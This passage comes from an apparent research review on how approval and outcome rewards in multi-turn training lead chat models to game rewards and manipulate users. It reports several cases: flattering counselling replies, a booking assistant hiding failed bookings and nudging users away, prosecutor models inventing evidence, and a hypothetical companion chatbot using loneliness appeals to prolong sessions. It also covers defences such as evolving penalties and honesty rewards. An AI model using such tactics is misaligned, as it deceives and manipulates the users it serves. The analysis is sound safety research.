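Two of the 13 habits that the researchers' system identified in the multi-turn run involved unearned praise, such as calling a patient's ordinary remark "powerful" or "perfect". Credit across turns isn't needed to explain this, because a single-reply run with a retrained reward model also produced praise for the patient's own insight. The system found no such habit in the original single-reply run, which on its own might suggest that the multi-turn model was cheering patients up to get better scores later.

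The experiment doesn't test for steering, although its reward could encourage it. The reward model learned from psychologists' preferences rather than the patient's, so the counsellor isn't directly rewarded for pleasing the patient. But averaging over several turns again combines scores that aren't comparable, because they come from different conversation histories. If the reward model scores replies to cheerful patients higher than replies to distressed ones, the average rewards the counsellor for cheering patients up. Baldo and colleagues don't report whether the patients changed over the conversations, or whether their state affected the scores.

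### Which remedies worked, and which backfired?

Williams and colleagues tried the common practice of mixing safety examples into later training, using two public datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only slightly. But the models scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the problem was under control.

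They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction to spot harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale that removed anything scoring above 2. In a fourth version, the model trained on the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits didn't add up when they were combined.

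In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to nudge users away from booking. The filter was less likely to catch this, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Users may also never notice the nudging, whereas they will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist.

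The filter failed for different reasons in different environments. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them, apparently by extrapolating from borderline ones that had passed. In booking-assistance and action-advice, many harmful conversations passed because the nudging was subtle. A judge looking for harmful statements may find nothing wrong with an answer that leaves out a risk. These two environments are also the ones with a second turn, where the benefit of a reply may appear only in what the user does next.

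Baldo and colleagues use a judge too, but they let its list of offences grow during training. Their method, Dynalize, works alongside the reward model:

- Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
- It can propose one new penalty at a time, and must find the habit in replies to at least two different prompts. A further check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it.
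- A smaller, faster model checks every new reply against the current list. Each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
- The method drops a penalty once sampled replies no longer trigger it.

The training reward is therefore

reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

In multi-turn training, the system deducts each penalty only once per conversation, no matter how many replies trigger it. For example, a counsellor model that loses half a point for asking several questions at once in its first reply loses nothing more if it does so again.

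The table shows results from single-reply training. MindEval runs from 1 to 6. The story benchmark runs from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

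Penalties slowed the decline and raised the peak. Two other judge models also rated the penalised model higher on the same counselling conversations. The largest gain was on a criterion that lowers scores for repetitive and formulaic language, which is close to what many of the penalties target. On held-out counselling prompts, the model trained without penalties averaged more than four of the listed habits per reply, while the penalised model averaged fewer than two. MindEval scores also stayed high in multi-turn training with penalties.

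Correcting the reward model once was less successful. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on the original 30,000 or so comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that favoured replies without the gamed habits. The counsellor again peaked and then declined, this time mostly through different habits. The retrained reward model agreed with human choices in 78.6% of test comparisons and the original in 78.5%, so ordinary accuracy did not show how easily a reward model could be exploited.

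Evolving penalties are a limited defence against steering because the instructions for proposing a penalty require that a judge be able to recognise the habit from a single reply. This works for stacked questions and empty praise, but it is poorly suited to a strategy spread over many turns, in which each reply looks acceptable and the harm lies in how the user changes. Baldo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can respond to a habit only after it appears in the model's replies.

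### Would people respond as simulated users do?

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users, which would have been expensive and, in settings like therapy-talk, ethically difficult. They cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This overlap is worrying, but it doesn't show that the training caused the harmful replies.

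Their main defence is that the simulation needs to be right about only a few people. If 2% of users reward harmful encouragement and the model can recognise them, the behaviour of the other 98% won't prevent the harm. The argument is strong for reward gaming in therapy-talk, since some people in distress plausibly reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. It is weaker for action-advice, where the result also depends on how advice changes what people do and whether they are pleased afterwards.

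Research on simulated users gives reasons to expect errors in both directions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), most general-purpose simulated customers made the assistant's job easier than real people did. Assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered information, tolerated mistakes and never became truly frustrated. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulated users behaved very differently from real ones in coding and writing tasks.

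Simulating users who are too patient may hide an incentive to manipulate, because an assistant loses little by admitting a failed booking to a user who doesn't mind. Williams and colleagues avoided this by telling the rater that users dislike errors, which probably made the simulated users more like real customers in that respect.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied how users respond after an assistant clearly agrees or disagrees with something they believe. Huang had language models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations and compared it with what the person had written. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged them and 8.2% after it endorsed their view. The main simulator, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

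The simulator reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judge model considered false, GPT-6 Luna disputed it 58% of the time, even though it was playing the person who held the belief. Real users did so 12% of the time. Training with this simulator would make endorsing a user's mistaken belief seem to backfire often, when most real users would let it pass. Huang measured pushback, not ratings, and had not planned the analysis of correctness in advance. Other simulators behaved differently. Two of Anthropic's Claude models responded to disagreement about as strongly as people did, but pushed back far more often overall.

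In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark replies that changed it. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked each model, playing the original poster, whether each reply had changed their mind. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some gave in too easily, including Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which accepted many arguments that had failed with the real poster. Others, including GPT-4o-mini, more often rejected arguments that had worked.

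GPT-4o-mini agreed with people least of the eight models, and it decided whether users would follow the chatbot's advice in the action-advice simulation. Williams and colleagues asked it to predict the user's behaviour as an observer, and Chen and colleagues found that all eight models were more resistant to persuasion when they judged as observers. If the same bias applies to advice about gambling or smoking, the simulation may have understated how easily the chatbot could influence people. Whether it does is quite uncertain, since changing an opinion in a debate differs from deciding to try something risky.

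Chen and colleagues found that people responded more to new ideas and confident language, while the models responded more to replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals, and more to credibility. An assistant trained on simulated users may therefore learn techniques that work poorly on people and miss some that would work well. Testing it on a second simulated user gives limited reassurance, because the models' judgments matched each other considerably more than any model's judgments matched people's.

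Some simulated users resist pressure better when they reason before answering. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities, describes 220 test situations in which an agent uses one of 11 manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or an appeal to money already spent. On the paper's measure of robustness, where lower is better, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 when it answered directly and 31.4 when it reasoned first. The larger version of the researchers' own simulator, which they trained to spot such tactics, scored 4.5. A developer could therefore make the same assistant appear persuasive or harmless by choosing a different simulated user. A more resistant simulator is not always more realistic, since real customers do fall for false urgency.

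Researchers have also made simulated users sound more human. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) instructed general-purpose models to act as users, and the best of them passed as natural in only 10.2% of conversations. Their own model, UserLM-2.0, passed in 71.8% after training to fool a detector that they kept retraining on its latest messages. When they left the detector unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in shorter conversations. Simulated users can thus exploit flaws in their own training rewards, and an assistant trained with them would learn to handle the resulting habits.

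Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a simulator when a judge model could not easily distinguish its messages from a particular person's. Human participants then picked the simulator's chat message over the real one 57% of the time. Both teams measure how natural a message sounds and how well it fits the user or task. A simulator could do well on these measures and still give a thumbs up where a person would not, or follow advice a person would ignore.

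The important question about an assistant trained on simulated users is how it behaves with real ones. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), earlier work had not systematically studied how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people. A similar study of steering would measure whether an assistant that learned to influence simulated users also changes what real people believe or do, and whether they rate it more highly as a result.

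## Do rewards for a conversation's outcome produce persuasion?

Developers can reward a whole conversation for the approval it earns or for its outcome. An approval reward depends on a judgment of the conversation, such as a star rating or a judge model's verdict. An outcome reward depends on an event, such as a sale, a changed opinion or a longer stay in the app. Some outcomes, such as a program passing its tests, have little to do with the user's state of mind. But when the outcome is something the user believes or decides, the reward directly favours persuasion, which becomes the goal of training instead of a side effect.

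A discount factor of zero doesn't remove the incentive to persuade in this case, because each reply's own reward already measures its influence on the user. The same is true of the rewards for changing a user's emotional state. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards of this sort by reading a simulated listener's beliefs at each turn from the listener model's internal scores. A discount factor above zero would also reward replies that only prepare the listener for later ones.

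An approval reward might limit persuasion. Suppose a salesperson who informs customers sells to 30% of them and gets an average rating of 0.8, while one who pressures them sells to 50% and gets 0.5. If a sale is worth 1 and the rating is added with weight w, pressuring earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.5w and informing earns 0.3 + 0.8w, so informing earns more when w exceeds two thirds. But if customers don't notice the pressure and rate both salespeople 0.8, pressuring earns more at any weight.

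### Selling a car for the highest price

The best-known test of an outcome reward in dialogue is Car Dealer, one of eight tasks in *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for multi-turn reinforcement learning. The model being trained plays a seller and another model plays the buyer. The benchmark is meant to test, among other abilities, whether training can credit earlier turns for a later outcome. *LMRL Gym* gives the example of a seller who mentions an especially attractive feature of the product and closes the sale several turns later. Training has to identify the earlier statement and reinforce it.

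Lang and colleagues used the task to test MTPO, their method for learning from comparisons of whole conversations, against training on an explicit reward. They trained small dealer and customer models on the benchmark's published conversations. Another model then read each new conversation and extracted the price of any sale, which served as the dealer's reward.

| What the dealer learned from | Method | Average reward (sale price) |
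|---|---|---|
| The price itself | Standard reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Comparisons computed from the price | MTPO | 57.1 |
| A reward model fitted to such comparisons | Multi-turn training with a learned reward | 53.2 |
| A preference model fitted to such comparisons | MTPO | 58.6 |

Each figure is an average over five runs, with a margin of 0.2 or 0.3. Learning from preferences therefore did as well as learning from the price, and clearly better than multi-turn training with a learned reward model. The experiment generated these preferences from the prices with the Bradley–Terry formula, without using customers' opinions, so the conversation that ended in a higher price was more likely to count as the preferred one. A developer can thus describe a method as preference training even when it rewards sales.

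Lang and colleagues compared prices rather than sales tactics, so the result doesn't show whether the dealer learned to describe cars better, hide their faults or hold out for a higher price. *EvoEmo* (2025) optimised sellers for their payoff in multi-turn price negotiations and found that they used manipulative and deceptive tactics. It attributes this to the language model's ability to manipulate, the incentive from the payoff and the opportunity a long conversation gives, since a seller can try out low-stakes moves early and wear down the buyer's resistance over several turns.

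Training on the economic result can also make a model harder to pressure. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer faced sellers who begged for a higher price or insulted it. It kept a positive surplus with all of them, while much larger untrained models gave away most of their surplus. With the insulting seller, its surplus was more than three times that of the most capable reasoning models. This helps whoever the buyer represents, but the same training would make the buyer equally unmoved by a seller who really was desperate.

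### Persuading people about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments with real people. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

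They tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The simpler one trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, at any point in a conversation, how far the participant's opinion would move. The chat model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. Participants stated their opinions only before and after the conversation, so the prediction covered everything that might follow a reply. The reward is therefore based on the conversation's outcome and credits a reply for its effects on later turns, but the system uses it only to choose among replies and leaves the chat model unchanged.

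On open-weight Llama models, choosing replies with the reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points, while its 0.26-point effect on persuasion could easily have been due to chance. Using the reward model raised the smallest model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an older version of the far larger GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points in persuasion on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

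The quantity of information seemed to persuade people. Across conditions, models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a system combining the best model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%.

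When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped after accounting for the total number of claims, so the falsehoods look like a by-product of saying more. Giving models information about the participant, such as their politics and the reasons for their view, added less than half a point to the models' persuasive effect. This is more reassuring than the simulated chatbot that learned to single out the 2% of users it could manipulate, but only about average voters. A few people could still be much easier to persuade with personal information.

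One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers instructed the models to argue with facts but gave them no special training. The models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

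Speed explains much of this lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Among people surveyed again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

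The fading wouldn't matter to a seller, because the sale would already have happened. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people each chose one of five books. When the assistant was set to persuade them, 61.1% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% and 26.8% in two other conditions and 20% for a random choice. If a developer rewarded conversations for sales, a model could earn a large reward without lastingly changing anyone's taste.

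None of these experiments trained a chat model from start to finish on changes in real people's opinions. They show that an outcome reward can improve persuasion even when a system uses it only to pick replies, and that people are persuadable enough to give such a reward many successes to reinforce.

### Does training on outcomes make models deceive?

To study deception, researchers need to separate changing someone's mind from misleading them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment:

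(distance of the listener's final beliefs from the truth − distance of their initial beliefs from the truth) / number of the speaker's replies.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and it has none. If the seller's one reply raises that belief to 90%, its distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so the belief misalignment score is +0.4. If the seller admits there is no garage and the belief drops to 10%, the score is −0.4. A measure of only the size of the change would score both replies the same. Belief misalignment also detects replies that mislead without stating anything false. Across 60 dialogues that people rated for deception, it correlated more strongly with their ratings (0.79) than four other measures did (0.58 to 0.74).

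Ordinary instruction training had mixed effects. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B misled a simulated patient about nutrition much less than the base model did (0.13 against 0.44), but it misled more when trying to get a buyer to view a house (0.49 against 0.37). The difference in the house task was larger for the 70-billion-parameter pair (0.67 against 0.20). The nutritionist and the patient have the same interests, whereas a seller can gain from a buyer's mistake.

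Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the small base model further on the house task with different rewards, using the KTO and PPO algorithms.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| KTO, rewarding task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, penalising false beliefs | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, doing both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
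| PPO, penalising false beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Rewarding task success alone hardly changed how much the seller misled the buyer. However, the task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the model learned to succeed at the task. The PPO result is more informative. Its score of 0.11 is 77.6% below the instruction-trained model's, which shows that multi-turn training can make a model more honest when the reward includes what the listener ends up believing.

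Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran the test in which outcome training did succeed. They took 1,221 criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. After each turn the juror gave a probability of conviction. The reward for the conversation was

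juror's final probability − juror's initial probability + a small bonus for correct formatting.

The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor initially raised a sceptical juror's probability of guilt, which started at 0.1, by an average of 0.49. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 0.86, which brought the probability to about 0.96. The 8-billion-parameter model's average increase grew from 0.37 to 0.86. The instructions described wrongful convictions as bad for the prosecution, but the reward did not depend on whether the accused was guilty.

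Although the prompt also included an instruction to be honest about the evidence, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more, and more often told the juror outright what to believe. By the end of training, nearly every trial with the sceptical juror contained an invented claim, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who started at 0.5. The fabrication carried over to the house and nutrition tasks, on which Wei and colleagues had not trained the models.

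The prosecutor models may not always have recognised that they were making claims up. Wei and colleagues showed the models claims they had invented and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. As training progressed, the models more often accepted the same false claims as true, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it. The researchers then taught the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics. Failing to recognise fabrications therefore wasn't the main cause of those tactics.

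To test how much the persuasion depended on these tactics, Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic in a conversation. After 200 steps, the models used 55% to 57% fewer such tactics, but their persuasive effect had risen by only 26% or 27%, whereas training without the penalty had raised it by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. Honest methods worked too, since logical argument also went with larger changes in belief, but the unpenalised reward did not favour them over the forbidden tactics.

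The juror in this experiment was unusually easy to fool because only the prosecutor saw the evidence list, so the juror could not check whether an item existed. That may be why invented evidence was associated with larger changes in belief here, while in the trials with people it added nothing beyond the number of claims. A fabricated item is also one more claim, and Wei and colleagues' analysis does not separate the effect of fabrication from the effect of making more claims. The increase in fabrication is solid for these small models, but its benefit with human jurors is less certain. The experiment also did not compare credit across turns with rewards for each reply alone. An invented witness can convince a juror immediately, so a model rewarded for each reply alone might well have learned to fabricate too.

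Similar trade-offs appear with other outcomes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences and told them to stay truthful. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement result is striking because engagement is the outcome a consumer app can measure most easily.

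Multi-turn training does not always push models toward persuasion. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a model trained through conversations in which it played every role and was scored on how well the social interaction went. The model became more willing to seek compromise, although the reward did not measure that directly. A prosecutor gains only if the juror is persuaded, whereas a model that plays every role in training also bears the effects of its tactics on the other side.

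### Does approval lead to the same behaviour?

Approval rewards are not necessarily safer than outcome rewards, because a user's satisfaction at the end of a conversation is also an outcome. A model can produce that state of mind by changing the user as well as by serving them. Carroll and colleagues' theory makes this point with the final-reward objective, under which the converted Bob approves even of his own conversion.

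Outcome and approval rewards still encourage different behavior. An outcome reward usually specifies a result, such as the user being convinced of guilt or owning the car, and the model has to bring the user to it. An approval reward specifies no such result, and the easiest way to please someone is often to agree with them, so the model adapts to the user. Approval rewards produce persuasion when it is easier to change what users want than to provide it. For example, the booking assistant described earlier had no ticket to offer and learned to raise doubts about the trip.

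Approval rewards seem able to discourage pressure that people notice, since someone who feels cornered will say so in the rating, and a judge model with sensible instructions should mark the pressure down too. But people miss a lot. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. People who had talked about donating also rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers, even though the AI had got them to give more money. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, likewise found that how persuasive people thought the AI was did not match how far their opinions had moved.

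Flattery is no easier to detect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a flattering model's competence and moral integrity 6% to 9% more than a neutral one's. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging systems, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Rewarding either satisfaction or longer conversations would have favoured the flattering system.

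Evidence from a deployed product is more mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

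The pattern changed when the harm had visibly happened. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values, or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, got far fewer thumbs up than average. Many of these users expressed regret, for instance about sending a personal message the assistant had drafted. But conversations in which users had taken on false beliefs still rated above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. So people do give bad influence lower ratings once they have felt the harm, but a rating at the end of the conversation often comes too early for that.

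A trained reward model can partly correct for this. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, then used a preference model of the kind used to train assistants to score 32 replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not change the rate of such behaviour much, even though the model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Choosing replies by raw user ratings would probably have raised the rate.

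A company's general training can also make a model more persuasive for reasons outsiders don't know. In the 2025 political trials, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's post-training, which may or may not have relied more on user approval. The 3.5-point gain is about as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues got when they deliberately made small models more persuasive.

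### When changing the user is the purpose

A teacher fails if a student's beliefs never change, and a therapist fails if a patient never feels or acts differently. Most useful conversations change the user somehow, so the amount of change can't distinguish good influence from bad.

Sharma and colleagues offer a better test. They say an assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. Changing someone's behaviour isn't disempowering by itself, and neither is deference, such as an adult choosing to follow someone else's guidance. By this definition, an assistant doesn't disempower a student by teaching them how photosynthesis works, or a smoker who wants to quit by talking them out of a cigarette. It does disempower a buyer who overpays because they believe in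 a garage that doesn't exist.

A model with a worthy goal may still use dishonest methods. Among the four tasks Abdulhai and colleagues studied, average belief misalignment was highest in charity fundraising. Wei and colleagues' models invented more facts after training, even when their task was to help a patient have more energy. A nutritionist rewarded for changing a patient's habits would get the same reward for a false claim about herbal tea as for a true one about exercise, provided both worked.

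It also matters whose goal the reward represents. Someone who books a tutor has chosen to be taught, while the car buyer never asked to pay more. People in a crisis are a hard case. Sharma and colleagues argue that immediate safety should come before a person's autonomy when, for example, they talk about suicide, and that protecting their independence at that moment could itself do harm. Few people would object to an assistant that steers such a person towards help, even against their wishes at the time. The tired user from earlier, who doesn't want a nudge to exercise but is later glad of it, is a similar case with much lower stakes.

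These cases also do not fit the simple ranking of approval over outcomes. Lang and colleagues' teaching experiment used an approval reward, although the model that wrote the example lessons also estimated the probability that the student had understood. For a real student, a test taken without help a week later would be a better reward than either, because the assistant could not raise the score by being pleasant or by persuading the student that checking answers is a waste of time. Therapy has no such test at the end of a session. A patient's report of feeling supported is easy to collect, but it rewards comfort, which may do harm elsewhere. In the 2026 sycophancy research, people who had used a flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

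## Can a model rated one reply at a time still learn to steer?

A developer can credit each reply only with its own rating and still reward steering. The rating may measure the rest of the session, or depend on what the user does next. A rater may score each reply only after reading the whole conversation. A company may keep whichever version of a model its users return to. A model may bring habits into chat from other kinds of training. Only the first of these routes comes with something close to a proof.

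### Ratings that cover the whole session

In 2016 YouTube's recommender ranked videos by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. It greedily chose the video with the highest prediction and did not plan beyond that choice. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system stops being myopic once its developers repeatedly retrain it on the sessions it produces. They write that some people who build recommenders already knew this, but that they themselves had found no published version of the argument.

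For a chat assistant, the session measure might be the number of messages the user sends. Write Q_i(h, y) for the average session result when the model gives reply y after history h and version i of the model writes all the later replies. The developers then repeat three steps:

1. They deploy version i and record its sessions.
2. They fit a predictor to the records, which estimates Q_i.
3. They build version i + 1, which always gives the reply with the highest prediction.

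Reinforcement learning researchers call this loop policy iteration. If version i + 1 replaces version i for a single reply, the average session result can't fall, because version i + 1 chooses the reply with the best result given how version i would continue. The same holds at every turn, so using version i + 1 throughout can't lower the result either. Once no change to a single reply improves the result, the model has reached the best policy for the whole session, which is also the target of training with full credit across turns.

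A companion chatbot illustrates how foresight builds up. Suppose it can open by answering the user's question or by asking something personal. If it answers, the user sends 3 more messages. After a personal question, the user sends 2 more messages if the chatbot then changes the subject, and 8 if it says how lonely it will be when they leave. Version 0 says this after 10% of its personal questions.

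| Records from | Messages expected after an answer | Messages expected after a personal question | What the next version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 3 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 | Opens with an answer, but appeals to loneliness if a personal exchange is already under way |
| Version 1 | 3 | 8 | Opens with a personal question, then appeals to loneliness |

Version 2 carries out a two-step plan, although every choice along the way was greedy. A plan with more steps may take more rounds of retraining.

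The guarantee requires accurate predictions, including for replies the current version rarely gives. Version 1 opens with answers, so its developers learn the new value of a personal question only if they vary its replies, perhaps at random. Otherwise the predictor keeps the outdated estimate of 2.6. The argument also assumes that users react the same way in each round. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that accurate estimates are hard to get, that real users change, and that recommenders often filter and reorder their choices for variety. They say nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect. They conclude that the horizon of a regularly retrained system is best thought of as the longest horizon in its metrics. If a company retrains a greedy system on whether users return after a month, the relevant horizon is a month.

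### Chatbots selected for engagement

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. They trained a small model to predict this label from the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter language model tuned on novels, wrote four candidate replies, and the system sent the one the small model scored highest.

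They also tried labelling a reply as good if the user didn't press the button for a different one. In a thirty-day test, they compared the chatbot using each of three versions of the predictor with the same chatbot using none.

| What the predictor estimates | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
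| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The predictor that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so people will sometimes prolong a conversation without wanting to come back.

In these labels, "continues" usually meant that the user sent one or two more messages, and requiring four or eight didn't help. Retraining a chatbot on such a label would therefore not give it a session-long horizon. Even so, in another test, a predictor trained on 12 million replies lengthened conversations by about 51%. A chatbot can therefore keep users talking much longer even when each reply only has to prompt the next message or two.

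Irvine and colleagues report running the loop once, without changing the chat model. They planned a "data fly-wheel", in which the newest conversations would alternately update the chat model and the predictor. This is close to the loop that Carroll and colleagues analyse, and would be the same with a session-length label. Irvine and colleagues don't report which kinds of reply became more common, so the gains could have come from better storytelling or from emotional pressure.

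Their results also suggest why a company might prefer behavioural measures to explicit ratings. Users gave four stars, the top mark, to 84.3% of the messages they rated, which leaves little to learn from. Selecting for four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error.

### When the next message is the rating

Users also reveal their opinion of a reply in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% repeated or refined a request while giving feedback on the last reply, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were repeated requests with feedback.

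Jin and colleagues turn this feedback into training pairs. When a user objects to a reply, a model rewrites the reply to meet the objection, and training favours the rewrite over the original. A second method summarises the user's past conversations as a "persona", a short description of their tastes. A reward model given the persona scores 64 candidate replies to a request, and training favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. With simulated users who pointed out faulty steps, the first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Both methods beat strong baselines on personalisation.

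The first method marks a reply as worse only if the user complains. Suppose two replies contain the same error. One invites the user to check the result, and the user finds the error and says so. The other says that checking is unnecessary, and the user moves on. Training then discourages only the first reply. A reply can thus avoid being marked as worse by making the user less likely to object, even though the update never uses a later reply's rating. If the user stops checking altogether, errors in later replies also go unreported, but the training pairs don't reward the reply that discouraged checking for that.

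The experiments could hardly have produced this effect. As in HelpSteer2, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had another model write new replies. These replies couldn't influence follow-ups that users had already written. The incentive would appear in a live product, where the user reacts to the model being trained. Jin and colleagues also discard a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original. This protects against following bad feedback but doesn't help when the user gives no feedback.

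Personas raise a separate problem of timing. A persona built only from what the user said before a reply can't reward that reply for changing the user's tastes. If developers build the persona from the user's full record, including later conversations, any tastes the reply changed help determine its rating, which is a version of the final-reward objective.

### Raters who read to the end

Suppose developers let a conversation finish, give a rater the transcript, and ask for a separate score for each reply. They then use each score to train the model only on the reply it rates. AI safety researchers have disagreed about whether this is still myopic training.

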